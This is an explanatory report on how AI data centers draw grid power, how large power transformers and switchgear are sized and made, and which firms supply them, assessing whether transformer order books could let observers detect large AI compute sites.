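# Who makes large power transformers, and what their order books could reveal about AI data centers

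## How a large data center takes power from the grid

Large AI data centers take electricity from the high-voltage grid through transformers, which lower the voltage, and switchgear, which cuts off the current when something fails. This equipment is heavy and mostly custom-built, and only a limited number of factories can make the largest transformers. An observer might therefore be able to find large sites by watching those factories. The observer could be a government that wants to know what a rival is building, or an inspector under one of the proposed international agreements to limit AI development. The most basic requirement is that large sites cannot do without large transformers, though the idea could fail for many other reasons.

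### Voltage, current and the transformer

The power a line carries is its voltage (the electrical pressure, in volts) times its current (the flow, in amperes), so a grid operator can send the same power as a small current at high voltage or a large current at low voltage. The small current loses far less power as heat in the wire, because the loss grows with the square of the current. The formula is P = I²R, where P is the power lost, I is the current, and R is the resistance of the wire.

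Suppose a line delivers 100 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) over the three conductors that alternating-current grids normally use. At 230 kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts), each conductor carries about 250 amperes. At 33 kV, each carries about 1,750 amperes, seven times as much, which produces nearly fifty times the heat in the same wire. At 415 volts, a common voltage inside American data centers, the current would be around 139,000 amperes, which is impractical to send even across a field.

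High voltage requires wide clearances and thick insulation, which makes it unsuitable near a building full of people and servers. Utilities therefore use it to move power over long distances, and the voltage comes down in steps as the power approaches its user.

A transformer makes each step. It has two coils of copper wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, flows through the first coil and produces a changing magnetic field. The core guides that field through the second coil, where the change induces a voltage. The ratio of turns sets the ratio of voltages. With seven turns on the first coil for every turn on the second, 230 kV goes in and about 33 kV comes out. The current rises about sevenfold, and the power stays the same apart from a small loss as heat. The core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, a magnetic material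 that few mills make.

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Review* (2022) defines a large power transformer as one rated at 100 MVA or more, and estimates that over 90 percent of the power consumed in the United States passes through at least one of these transformers. No industry standard defines "large", and some market reports set the threshold at 60 MVA, a difference that matters a good deal for data centers.

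### From the line to the rack

A site that draws more than about 100 MW normally sits close to a transmission line that operates at between 138 and 500 kV. Medium-voltage lines (roughly 1 to 35 kV) carry much less power, and in some areas regulators cap the power a customer may draw at each voltage. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, trace the path from the transmission line to the servers.

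The line ends in a substation, a fenced yard on or beside the site that the developer either builds or pays the utility to build. The current first passes through high-voltage switchgear, which switches and isolates circuits. The switchgear consists of circuit breakers, which interrupt the current within a fraction of a second when a fault occurs; protective relays, which measure the current and trip the breakers; and disconnectors, which open a gap in the circuit so that crews can work safely. The current then flows to the main transformers, which lower the voltage to 11, 25 or 33 kV.

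Medium-voltage switchgear then splits the power among the buildings. It does the same job as the equipment at the line but comes in factory-assembled metal cabinets, and designers usually give each server hall two independent feeds. Cables run from the cabinets to distribution transformers beside the halls, small units of typically 2.5 or 3 MVA that lower the voltage to 415 volts. The cables from there to the servers are short, so the heavy current loses little energy as heat.

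Two kinds of backup connect at this low voltage. A generator of matching size, usually diesel, sits next to each distribution transformer and needs about a minute to start and take the load. An uninterruptible power supply, essentially a bank of batteries with electronics that respond within about ten milliseconds, provides power during that minute. It commonly stores enough energy for five to ten minutes. The power then passes through distribution units to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, where power supplies convert it for the chips.

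The equipment below the main transformers comes in repeated blocks. In one Microsoft design that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reconstruct from aerial images, a building with 48 MW for computing has five halls, each with four generators and four distribution transformers. Meta engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe one of the company's own data centers, a 150 MW site with five buildings of about 30 MW, four halls in each building and three main switchboards in each hall. Each of the sixty switchboards is rated at about 3 MW, of which planners assign 2.7 MW to computing equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling and other mechanical systems. Further down, a panel of just under 200 kW feeds about four racks, each holding 36 Nvidia GB200 processors.

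The units near the racks are small, numerous and standard. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that builders size these units so that they can buy cheap equipment that many other industries also use. By contrast, a site needs only a few main transformers at its substation. Manufacturers generally design each one for the particular line it will connect to, and delivery took more than a year even in 2024. The substation is therefore the natural place to look for a chokepoint, meaning a stage with so few suppliers that watching them would cover nearly all of the trade.

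### How many MVA a site needs

The sizing rule has two parts. The first converts megawatts into megavolt-amperes:

MVA needed = MW ÷ power factor

The power factor is the share of the supplied volt-amperes that does useful work. In an alternating-current circuit, the current is not perfectly in step with the voltage, so some of it moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment without delivering net energy. The transformer still has to carry this current, so its rating must allow for it. A power factor of 0.95 is reasonable for a large data center, though cautious planners use 0.90.

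Most large data centers follow a design known as N+1. If the load needs N transformers, the owner installs one more, so that any one of them can fail without an outage. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe all the transformers, including the spare, sharing the load, with each running below its rating. They say this is partly because new transformers sometimes fail when first switched on and it is better to learn this early, and partly because a transformer that never runs deteriorates.

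Applied to three sites at a power factor of 0.95, with the megawatts covering everything on the site, cooling included, the rule gives these results:

| Peak power of the site | Capacity needed | With larger units, spare included | With smaller units, spare included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10.5 MVA | two of 12 MVA | three of 6 MVA |
| 100 MW | 105 MVA | two of 120 MVA | three of 60 MVA |
| 1,000 MW | 1,053 MVA | five of 300 MVA | nineteen of 60 MVA |

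The 10 MW site is irrelevant to tracking the makers of large transformers. Any main transformers it has are a tenth of the size that counts as large, and it may well have none, since utilities can deliver 10 MW at medium voltage.

Whether the 100 MW site appears in the order books for large power transformers depends on its design. It appears if the owner buys two 120 MVA units, either of which can carry the whole load, but not if the owner buys three 60 MVA units, any two of which can. An owner could choose the smaller units without trying to hide the site, because they give the same protection against a single failure with a smaller spare, so the installed capacity is 180 MVA instead of 240 MVA. However, this design needs a third set of connections and breakers, and a bigger yard.

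Data centers seem to favor the smaller units. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the typical high-voltage transformer at a data center between 50 and 100 MVA. Their example is a 150 MW campus with two 80 MVA units plus a spare. The margin is thin, because at a power factor of 0.90 the campus would need 167 MVA, more than two units could carry. So even a site 50% larger than the one in the table can do without any large power transformers, as the Department of Energy defines them.

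An observer could lower the cut-off to 60 MVA, which would just include the three transformers at the 100 MW site. But three 55 MVA transformers would serve the site equally well and would not be counted. A lower cut-off would also include many more transformers that have nothing to do with computing. The U.S. Department of Energy cites a market estimate that about 12,500 power transformers were sold worldwide in 2020, of which about 4,600 were rated at 61 MVA or more.

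At 1,000 MW the larger units become more attractive, since nineteen small transformers need nineteen sets of switchgear. But campuses tend to grow in stages, and a developer can instead repeat a substation that already works. Ten copies of the 100 MW design would need thirty transformers of 60 MVA, including one spare in each group of three. The first Colossus site of Elon Musk's company xAI, in Memphis, grew in stages. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* reports a first substation of 150 MW and plans for a second that would bring the supply to 300 MW. Meta's 150 MW data center is likewise one part of a buildout of about 1,000 MW.

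A campus that buys only small transformers may still depend on a large one further up the line, where the utility steps 345 or 500 kV down to 138 kV. If the nearby grid already has enough spare capacity at that step, the campus leads to no new order. If not, the utility orders a large transformer, but the order looks like any other grid reinforcement.

### From megawatts to chips

Observers care about a data center's megawatts only because they indicate its computing power. Analysts usually measure that power in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Two studies of how governments might verify AI agreements give the most common conversions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents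 at about 10 MW.

The second figure would be 13 MW if it were strictly proportional to the first. Both come from the same Nvidia datasheet, and the gap is mostly rounding. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities that differ by factors of ten, so 10 MW is close enough for their purpose. The underlying number is about 1,275 watts per chip. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) breaks this into 700 watts for the H100 itself and about 575 for its share of the rest of the server, including ordinary processors, network cards and losses in the power supplies.

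A cluster also needs storage, network switches and supporting computers outside those servers. Patel and Nishball add about 10 percent for them, which brings the total to 140 MW for 100,000 chips, though they round it up to 150. Meta's planning figures are close to the 140 MW estimate, with 108,000 H100s in 150 MW, or 139 MW per 100,000.

These figures exclude the cooling of the building, which the transformers also have to supply. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks such sites from satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks sites by IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware, and multiplies that by 1.2 to 1.4 to get the peak for the whole facility. At that ratio, 100,000 H100s with 140 MW of IT power need about 170 to 195 MW at the substation. By the same calculation in reverse, the three sites in the table would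 hold roughly 5,000 to 6,000 H100s, 50,000 to 60,000, and 500,000 to 600,000.

Even someone who knows the chip model and the substation's capacity can only roughly estimate the number of chips, because operators can run them below maximum power. Meta found that limiting each GB200 to 960 watts, down from a maximum of 1,200, slowed each chip only slightly and made room for 86,000 of them in 150 MW instead of 74,000, so the cluster as a whole did about 11 percent more work. Transformer ratings also show how much power a site can draw, not how much it does draw. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

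As of November 2026, the largest current campus on Epoch AI's list is Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. xAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, and it expects four out of five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 to estimate peak power at Amazon sites, which would put New Carlisle's peak near 1,240 MW. By the sizing rule, the campus would then need about 1,310 MVA of transformers, or six 300 MVA units including a spare, though this is a calculation rather than a count of installed units. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, more than twice New Carlisle's present IT power.

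New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates their combined capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents. That is 127 MW of IT power per 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as for actual H100s. Newer hardware does more computing per megawatt. The GB200s in Meta's 150 MW do 1.9 times the work that H100s would have done with the same power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that OpenAI's planned campus in New Mexico, with 1,750 MW of IT power, will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, or about 34 MW per 100,000.

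This trend makes AI data centers harder to detect from transformer orders, because each year the same amount of computing needs a smaller substation. At the density projected for New Mexico, the 100 MW site with its three 60 MVA transformers would hold between 200,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data center in the world had 200,000 in February 2025.

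## How a large power transformer is made, and why few factories can do it

A factory needs 12 to 16 weeks to build a large power transformer once all the materials have arrived, and another week to test it, according to manufacturers that the U.S. Department of Energy interviewed. Much of the work is manual, and a small error early on can ruin the finished unit. *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024), from the American maker Prolec GE Waukesha, lists eight stages at which quality is critical, from the copper wire to the final test.

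### From the specification to the test hall

The buyer specifies the voltage on each side, the MVA rating, the acceptable losses and noise, and the maximum shipping size and weight that the route to the site allows. The buyer also sets the impedance, which determines how much current flows through the transformer during a short circuit. The site's circuit breakers may be unable to interrupt a fault if the impedance is too low, and the voltage sags under heavy load if it is too high.

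Engineers then design the unit, usually from scratch. *The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2020) describes the design as a balance between material costs, electrical losses, labor hours, and the limits of the plant and of shipping. *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (International Energy Agency [IEA], 2025) adds the grid's layout, the expected load and the space on site. The maker therefore knows much about a substation before production starts.

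The core makes up about 40 percent of the transformer's weight. Computer-controlled machines cut electrical steel into sheets roughly a quarter of a millimeter thick, and workers stack them into upright legs joined by horizontal yokes. The core is made of thin sheets because the changing magnetic field would drive currents around inside a solid block of steel and overheat it. The joints require the most care. Gaps between sheets raise energy losses and noise, and a burr from a blunt blade can connect neighboring sheets and create a hot spot. The finished core, which the Department of Energy puts at 25 to 32 tonnes, lies flat until a machine tilts it upright, which must be done without bending it.

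Meanwhile, other workers wind the coils in a clean, temperature-controlled room. They use a cable of flat, enameled copper strips that swap places along its length, so that each strip carries an equal share of the current. Spacers of pressboard, a dense board made from wood pulp, leave channels for the cooling oil. Virginia Transformer's *Transforming Energy for America* describes the winders as "extremely skilled and experienced", though the company has also bought automated winding machines to reduce human error. A badly wound coil may work for years and then fail during a short circuit elsewhere on the grid. The force on a winding grows with the square of the current, so ten times the normal current produces a hundred times the normal force. Under that force, a loose coil shifts and tears its insulation. The factory presses and clamps each coil to prevent this.

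A crane lowers two to five coils, one inside another, over each leg of the core. Workers then close the top of the core, connect the leads, and check the turns ratio while a mistake is still fairly cheap to correct.

The assembly then goes into an oven. Paper and pressboard hold 8 to 10 percent water by weight, according to Virginia Transformer, and the water weakens the insulation and makes it age faster. A unit with five tonnes of insulation would enter the oven with 400 to 500 kilograms of water, and factories commonly aim to get the water content below half a percent. The usual method for large units is vapor-phase drying, in which hot kerosene vapor condenses on the coils and heats them evenly, and a vacuum then draws the water out. Operators place temperature sensors at several depths in the coils and check the chamber for leaks before they start, according to *Vapor phase transformer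 drying*, Part II. In Part I, Steeves considers the method the most effective one for a factory but a poor one in the field, partly because leftover kerosene can change the temperature at which the transformer's oil ignites. A maker without a large enough oven therefore cannot simply dry the transformer after delivery instead.

Welders have to finish the steel tank before the drying ends, because the insulation starts to absorb moisture again as soon as it is exposed to air. A crew tightens the clamps, lowers the assembly into the tank, seals the tank, and fills it with oil under vacuum. Dust or a trapped bubble can cause tiny electrical discharges that slowly erode the insulation.

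In the test hall, engineers measure the voltage ratio, the losses and the impedance. They run the unit hot, look for internal discharges, and apply voltage surges that simulate lightning. If a transformer fails, workers may have to drain the oil, take the unit apart and dry it again. The Department of Energy found that American plants have only one or two test beds each, and that a large unit occupies one for about a week, compared with a day for other types. A plant with one bed can therefore test at most about 50 large transformers a year.

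### Why a maker of 60 MVA units cannot simply build 500 MVA ones

Suppose a designer enlarges a transformer by the same factor in every direction and works the steel and copper just as hard. The voltage per turn grows with the cross-section of the core and the current with the cross-section of the copper. If L is the length of the transformer, then:

rating ∝ L⁴, weight and heat ∝ L³, surface ∝ L²

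A 500 MVA unit has 8.3 times the rating of a 60 MVA unit. By this rule, it is 1.7 times as long, wide and high, and weighs 4.9 times as much, so if the smaller unit weighs 80 tonnes, the larger one weighs nearly 400. It also produces 4.9 times the heat but has only 2.9 times the surface to lose it through, so it needs more elaborate cooling. Real designs depart from the rule, but the Department of Commerce also reports that the largest units weigh over 400 tons.

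A factory that makes 500 MVA transformers needs stronger cranes that lift higher, a stronger floor, larger winding machines, and a larger oven than one that makes smaller units. The Department of Commerce found that makers of smaller units typically lack the overhead cranes and the equipment for annealing (heat-treating) core steel that they would need to build large ones.

Larger transformers also take more power to test. To measure how hot a transformer gets, engineers short-circuit one winding and feed the other until the full current flows. This requires a supply equal to the transformer's rating times its impedance. With an impedance of 12 percent, that is about 7 MVA for the 60 MVA unit and 60 MVA for the 500 MVA unit.

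Higher voltage increases the stress on the insulation even if the MVA rating stays the same. In the United States, a 138 kV winding typically has to withstand a lightning pulse of about 650 kV, and a 500 kV winding has to withstand about 1,550 kV. Doubling the width of an oil gap does not double the voltage it can withstand, so designers divide the gap with layers of pressboard. These layers create more places where dirt, moisture or a misplaced part can cause a failure. The test hall also has to be big enough that the pulse does not jump to the wall.

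The Department of Energy's 2022 list of North American plants shows how much these limits vary. Niagara Power Transformer in Buffalo could build transformers of up to 100 MVA and 138 kV. Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia could build up to 150 MVA and 230 kV, while its plant in Quebec could reach 1,400 MVA and 765 kV. Hitachi Energy knew how to build bigger transformers, so the limit in Virginia came from the plant.

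This barrier is of limited use for observing data centers, because many of them do not need to buy the units made by the factories that are hardest to replicate. Every plant on the list could build the 60 MVA, 138 kV transformer that suits a 100 MW site.

### What keeps new makers out

The Department of Commerce cites an estimate that it would take at least four years to establish production of large transformers in the United States. The IEA values Siemens Energy's first American power transformer factory, announced in 2024, at $150 million. Reopening an existing plant is also expensive. When the Korean company Hyosung bought Mitsubishi's closed plant in Memphis, it planned to invest $103 million and hire 131 workers.

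A new plant also needs skilled workers, who are hard to find. In the Department of Commerce's survey of the American transformer industry, 89 percent of companies reported that they had difficulty finding qualified or experienced workers. Makers of large units were short of winders, welders, testers and design engineers. Few schools or universities teach these skills, so companies have to train people themselves, and many of the workers who could teach them are close to retirement.

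Utilities expect a transformer to last 30 to 40 years. Before they accept bids from a manufacturer, they commonly inspect the factory, review its designs and ask how similar units have performed in service. These checks also make it hard for new manufacturers to enter the market, because they have no service record and cannot build one without orders. According to the IEA, the market relies on long-standing relationships between buyers and suppliers because the equipment is custom-made and failures can be damaging.

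Even companies that overcome all these obstacles may not stay in the market. The Portuguese company Efacec, Mitsubishi and Hyundai all opened plants for large transformers in the United States before 2014, but by 2020 only Hyundai was still making them there. Weak demand was part of the problem, as the remaining plants were using less than 40 percent of their capacity. Order books have since filled up, but the IEA reports that some manufacturers still doubt that demand will last long enough to pay for new factories.

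### Electrical steel and the argument over the Butler mill

The IEA estimates that grain-oriented electrical steel accounts for more than 20 percent of the cost of a large transformer. A mill melts steel with about 3 percent silicon, rolls it into thin strip, and heats it so that its crystals line up along the strip, the direction in which the magnetic field will run. Silicon reduces energy losses in the core but makes the steel prone to cracking, and the crystals line up only if the mill precisely controls small amounts of other elements. For the best grades, a laser or a mechanical tool then scores fine lines across the surface, which reduces losses further.

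In 2022 the Department of Energy counted 13 manufacturers of transformer steel outside the United States and one inside. Only those in Japan, South Korea and Germany could meet the specifications that American efficiency standards then required. China makes about a third of the world's output, according to the IEA, and uses much of it at home. The 39 American buyers that the Department of Commerce surveyed made 93 percent of their 2019 purchases from four suppliers. Some mills have switched to making the steel used in electric-car motors, which contributed to a doubling of the price of transformer steel between 2021 and mid-2023.

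The American producer is Cleveland-Cliffs, whose mill in Butler, Pennsylvania, has had no domestic competitor since 2016. Critics question whether it makes the right grades. *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026), an article for the Breakthrough Institute, a California research center, calls for more modern electrical steel. The company's chief executive, Lourenco Goncalves, considers both the steel and the mill essential, according to *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential* (McCormick, 2026).

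Transformer makers had made specific complaints to the Department of Commerce in 2020:

- Butler did not make a mid-priced grade that mills in Japan, South Korea and China sold widely.
- It did not make scored steel that keeps its low losses after heat treatment. Small transformers with wound cores need this type.
- Its scored steel was at most 920 millimeters wide, while the cores of larger transformers need strip wider than 932. A maker can join two pieces, but this costs more and increases losses.

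The company replied that it could make highly efficient steel, and transformer makers confirmed this. But it said it could not justify expanding production at the prices of the time. It blamed unfairly cheap imports, while its customers blamed old equipment.

The dispute also involves a rival material, amorphous metal, which is an iron alloy without a regular crystal structure. It can cut some core losses by 70 to 80 percent, so stricter efficiency rules favor it. Goncalves was speaking while the Department of Energy reconsidered a 2024 efficiency rule for transformers. E&E News' *Meet the metal that could transform the grid* describes the metal's American producer, Metglas, as at odds with most of the power industry and the older steel companies, which argue that a switch could worsen the transformer shortage. This part of the dispute hardly affects large power transformers, since manufacturers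 mostly use amorphous metal in units of 1 MVA or less.

The federal government has since committed $75 million to the mill, as Glover (2026) reported in *Feds, Cleveland-Cliffs tout $200M investment in Butler Works*. That is in addition to $200 million from the company, according to WPXI's *Butler steel mill gets millions of dollars to boost production* (2026). The project includes an induction heater to control the steel's temperature more precisely, and should raise output by 25 percent when it is complete in 2028. More steel would ease the shortage, but it would not by itself add the missing grades or widen the strip.

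The Department of Energy reported in 2022 that American makers of large transformers used only imported electrical steel. Watching the Butler mill, the only American producer, would therefore have revealed almost nothing about these manufacturers.

### Tap changers, bushings and insulation

A transformer needs several other specialized parts. A tap changer adjusts the ratio of turns to keep the output voltage steady, and most buyers want the type that can do this under load. Bushings carry the current through the wall of the tank without letting it jump to the metal. The Department of Energy found only a few American makers of each:

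| Input | Makers with U.S. production in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Tap changers | Hitachi Energy, Quality Switch, SPX Transformer Solutions (now part of Prolec GE) |
| Bushings | Hitachi Energy, PCORE Electric, Fostoria |
| Paper, pressboard and other solid insulation | Weidmann, Cindus, DuPont |
| Copper winding cable | two or three of Sam Dong, Essex Furukawa and REA |

A defect in a tap changer or bushing can destroy an otherwise sound transformer. A tap changer produces small arcs each time it switches under load, so it has its own oil compartment to keep the debris out of the main tank. The core of a bushing is oil-soaked paper wound around a conductor, with thin conducting layers that spread the electric field evenly. Moisture or gas trapped in the core can lead to an electrical breakdown. High-voltage bushings could take up to five months to arrive.

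Of these inputs, tap changers may have the most concentrated global supply. American transformer companies told the Department of Energy that they knew of only one reliable supplier besides the three domestic makers, a German company that was more expensive and slower to deliver. The best-known German specialist is Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen, though China also has large producers.

Fewer companies make electrical steel than finished large transformers. The Department of Energy counts 14 steel producers, while the Department of Commerce cites a 2014 estimate of at least 30 makers of large power transformers in China alone. But steel producers are much further up the supply chain from the data center. They sell coils, often to a separate company that cuts them into sheets or builds complete cores, and the same coil can end up in transformers for several customers. Steel for one campus would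 also be hard to notice, because the six 300 MVA units estimated for New Carlisle would contain only 600 tonnes, even at a generous 100 tonnes per core, and the world produces millions of tonnes a year.

The Department of Commerce ran into this problem when it asked companies in the industry whether their products served American military sites or equipment. Most could not give specific answers, because such sales usually went through other companies. A supplier of steel or wire would have the same difficulty telling whether its products ended up in data centers.

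A tap changer maker would know somewhat more. It needs the current, the voltage and the number of steps, and could estimate the transformer's size from them. It does not need to know where the transformer will be installed, whereas the transformer maker has to know that, or at least where to deliver it.

### High-voltage switchgear

The substation also needs a high-voltage circuit breaker for each main transformer and usually for each incoming line. When a breaker opens under load, the current continues across the gap as an arc. The breaker blasts the arc with gas and puts it out at a moment when the alternating current passes through zero. Most high-voltage breakers use sulfur hexafluoride, an excellent insulator but a very powerful greenhouse gas, and manufacturers have begun to replace it with vacuum interrupters and other gases.

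The hardest part for a new breaker maker is proving that a design works. A breaker that fails to interrupt a fault can explode. A fault of 40,000 amperes on a 145 kV system corresponds to about 10,000 MVA, roughly a hundred times the load of a 100 MW site. Few laboratories can reproduce such conditions, and even they often supply the current from one source and the voltage from another. However, the manufacturer runs these tests on a sample of each design, and the many copies it can then build need only routine checks. A breaker factory also does not need the heavy cranes or large drying ovens of a transformer plant.

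Gas-insulated switchgear puts the breakers, disconnectors and conductors inside sealed metal pipes full of pressurized gas. It needs a fraction of the space of an open-air yard, which suits cramped sites. Its makers need precise castings, insulators without internal bubbles, and very clean assembly halls, because a loose metal shaving inside a pipe can cause a flashover. Crews test the equipment again after assembling it on site.

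Switchgear does not look like a tighter chokepoint than transformers. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric make both, and several other companies in Japan and China make switchgear. Breakers come in standard voltage classes, so the same 145 kV model can protect a data center's transformer or a town's, and a utility can keep spares without assigning them to a site. Makers of gas-insulated switchgear learn more about its use because they have to arrange the modules for a particular substation, so they see how many lines and transformers it will connect.

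## Which firms and countries make them

The table gives the head offices of ten leading makers and some of the plants where they build large power transformers. It leaves out many smaller companies, including most of the Chinese ones.

| Maker | Head office | Some of its plants |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy | Zurich, Switzerland | Ludvika (Sweden), Bad Honnef (Germany), Varennes (Quebec), Chongqing (China) |
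| Siemens Energy | Munich, Germany | Nuremberg (Germany), Weiz (Austria) |
| GE Vernova | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Stafford (England), Waukesha (Wisconsin), Monterrey area (Mexico) |
| HD Hyundai Electric | Seongnam, South Korea | Ulsan (South Korea), Montgomery (Alabama) |
| Hyosung Heavy Industries | Seoul, South Korea | Changwon (South Korea), Memphis (Tennessee) |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Tokyo, Japan | Ako (Japan) |
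| Toshiba | Kawasaki, Japan | Kawasaki (Japan), Hyderabad area (India) |
| TBEA | Changji, China | Shenyang, Hengyang, Changji (China) |
| China XD | Xi'an, China | Xi'an, Changzhou (China) |
| Baobian | Baoding, China | Baoding, Qinhuangdao (China) |

### The makers one by one

Hitachi Energy calls itself the world's largest transformer maker. The Japanese group Hitachi bought most of the business from ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering company, in 2020 and the rest in 2022. Hitachi Energy's revenue was around $16 billion in the year to March 2025, but that also includes switchgear, converter stations for direct-current lines, and software. The IEA lists sites in Germany, China, Vietnam, Australia, Brazil and the United States in the company's current expansion program, so Hitachi Energy's records would cover factories on five continents.

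Siemens Energy reports its transformers as part of a division called Grid Technologies, which also makes switchgear and converter stations. The division took more than €21 billion of orders in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to tED Magazine's *Siemens Energy increases mid term outlook*. Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Pre-close call summary* (2026) puts the division's backlog, the orders it has accepted but not yet fulfilled, at €42 billion, double the level two years earlier. The summary also gives a lead time of about five years for large transformers. Such a long wait would help an observer, because the order for a data center could enter the backlog years before the data center opens. Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that the company plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030.

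GE Vernova, which General Electric spun off in 2024, became a much larger transformer maker in February 2026, when it paid $5.275 billion for the half of Prolec GE it did not already own. GE Vernova (2026) describes Prolec GE as having about 10,000 employees and seven plants in the Americas, five of them in the United States. The combined business is part of GE Vernova's Electrification segment. In the third quarter of 2026, the segment had revenue of $3.9 billion and an equipment backlog of $42.2 billion, up 60 percent in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (2026). In its first-quarter results, GE Vernova (2026) attributed $5 billion of new backlog to Prolec GE, without which the increase would have been roughly 40 percent.

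GE Vernova has also agreed to buy Trench Group for $9 billion, and the deal should close in late 2027. Trench, which used to belong to Siemens Energy, makes bushings and other high-voltage parts. The purchase would give GE Vernova control of a company that supplies rival transformer makers.

The two Korean companies are smaller. HD Hyundai Electric had revenue of about 3.3 trillion won ($2.4 billion) in 2024, less than GE Vernova's Electrification segment now takes in each quarter. Hyosung Heavy Industries reported about 4.9 trillion won, but that includes its construction business. Both build transformers for 765 kV, the highest voltage on the Korean and American grids, and both have a plant in the United States.

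In Japan, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba build the largest units, and Fuji Electric and Meidensha also make power transformers. Japanese makers have produced little in North America since Mitsubishi left Memphis.

The three Chinese companies, TBEA, China XD and Baobian, make some of the largest transformers and have all supplied equipment for ultra-high-voltage lines. China's alternating-current lines run at up to 1,000 kV, and a substation on a 1,000 kV line typically uses single-phase transformers of 1,000 MVA each, in sets of three. TBEA is a private company that also sells coal and polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels. China XD and Baobian are state-owned.

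Published accounts are therefore a poor guide to how many large transformers each company makes. Every company in the table reports them together with other products. A backlog in euros or dollars also does not show how many units a maker will ship, how large they are, or where they will go, details that are in the individual contracts.

### Makers of high-voltage switchgear

Most of the companies in the table, including Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba and China XD, also make high-voltage switchgear. China also has several switchgear specialists, such as Pinggao in Henan province and Taikai in Shandong. Pinggao and China XD share a state-owned parent, China Electric Equipment Group, so an analyst could count them as two makers or as one.

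A cartel case shows how few companies used to compete for this work. In 2007 the European Commission found that 11 groups had run a cartel in gas-insulated switchgear from 1988 to 2004, and it imposed fines of about €750 million. The members included ABB, Siemens, Alstom, Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi. They told one another about customers' calls for tender and shared out the projects, so a small group of makers could keep track of substation projects in many countries. A comparable group today would have to include the Chinese makers to do the same.

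### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure is the combined share of the four largest suppliers, but it does not show how evenly that share is split among them. A combined share of 50 percent could mean four suppliers with 12.5 percent each, or one with 47 percent and three with 1 percent each.

The Herfindahl index deals with this by squaring each supplier's share before adding them up:

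H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here, s is a supplier's share in percent and n is the number of suppliers. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers score 100. In the example above, the four equal suppliers contribute 625 points in total and the four unequal suppliers contribute 2,212. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies call a market moderately concentrated above 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

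The best public data on large units cover trade. The IEA values global trade in power transformers in 2023 at $13.5 billion, and its breakdown by exporter uses a cut-off of 10 MVA. China, South Korea, Turkey and Italy accounted for half of the trade, and China alone for a quarter. The dollar total may include smaller units than the breakdown, because a quarter of $13.5 billion is about $3.4 billion, while the scale on the IEA's chart of exporters ends at $2 billion. The calculation below uses only the shares.

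The top-four share is 50 percent. The IEA's text does not give separate shares for South Korea, Turkey and Italy, or for the countries behind them, but the available figures are enough to set limits on the index:

1. China contributes 25² = 625.
2. South Korea, Turkey and Italy share another 25 percent. Their contribution is smallest if they are equal, at 8.33 percent each, which gives 3 × 69.4 = 208.
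3. If many small exporters share the remaining 50 percent, they add almost nothing. The index is therefore at least 625 + 208 = 833.
4. No other exporter can be larger than the fourth-largest. If the second, third and fourth are equal, the remaining 50 percent can come from at most six countries of the same size, which add 6 × 69.4 = 417. The total is then 1,250. Making the top four less equal does not raise the limit, because the countries behind them then have to be smaller.

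The index for exporting countries is thus between 833 and 1,250, equivalent to eight to twelve equal exporters. At most, this is moderate concentration.

Newer figures can't be used for the same calculation because they cover a different set of products. The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026) lists China, Mexico, Europe and South Korea as the main exporters in 2024, but its figures include transformers of all sizes and treat Europe as one exporter. Mexico was not among the top four exporters of larger units in 2023. The combined value of exports and imports more than doubled from 2020 to 2024, but the IEA attributes much of the increase to higher prices and finds little evidence that more transformers are crossing borders.

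### How the answer changes with the definition

Trade data leave out transformers that stay in the country where they were made. This matters most for China, which builds more grid than any other country and supplies most of it from its own factories. If China has 60 percent of the world's production capacity, as several sources report, the country index for capacity is at least 60², or 3,600. It could reach 5,200 if one other country had the remaining 40 percent. The industry therefore looks highly concentrated when measured by capacity, even though it looks fairly open when measured by exports.

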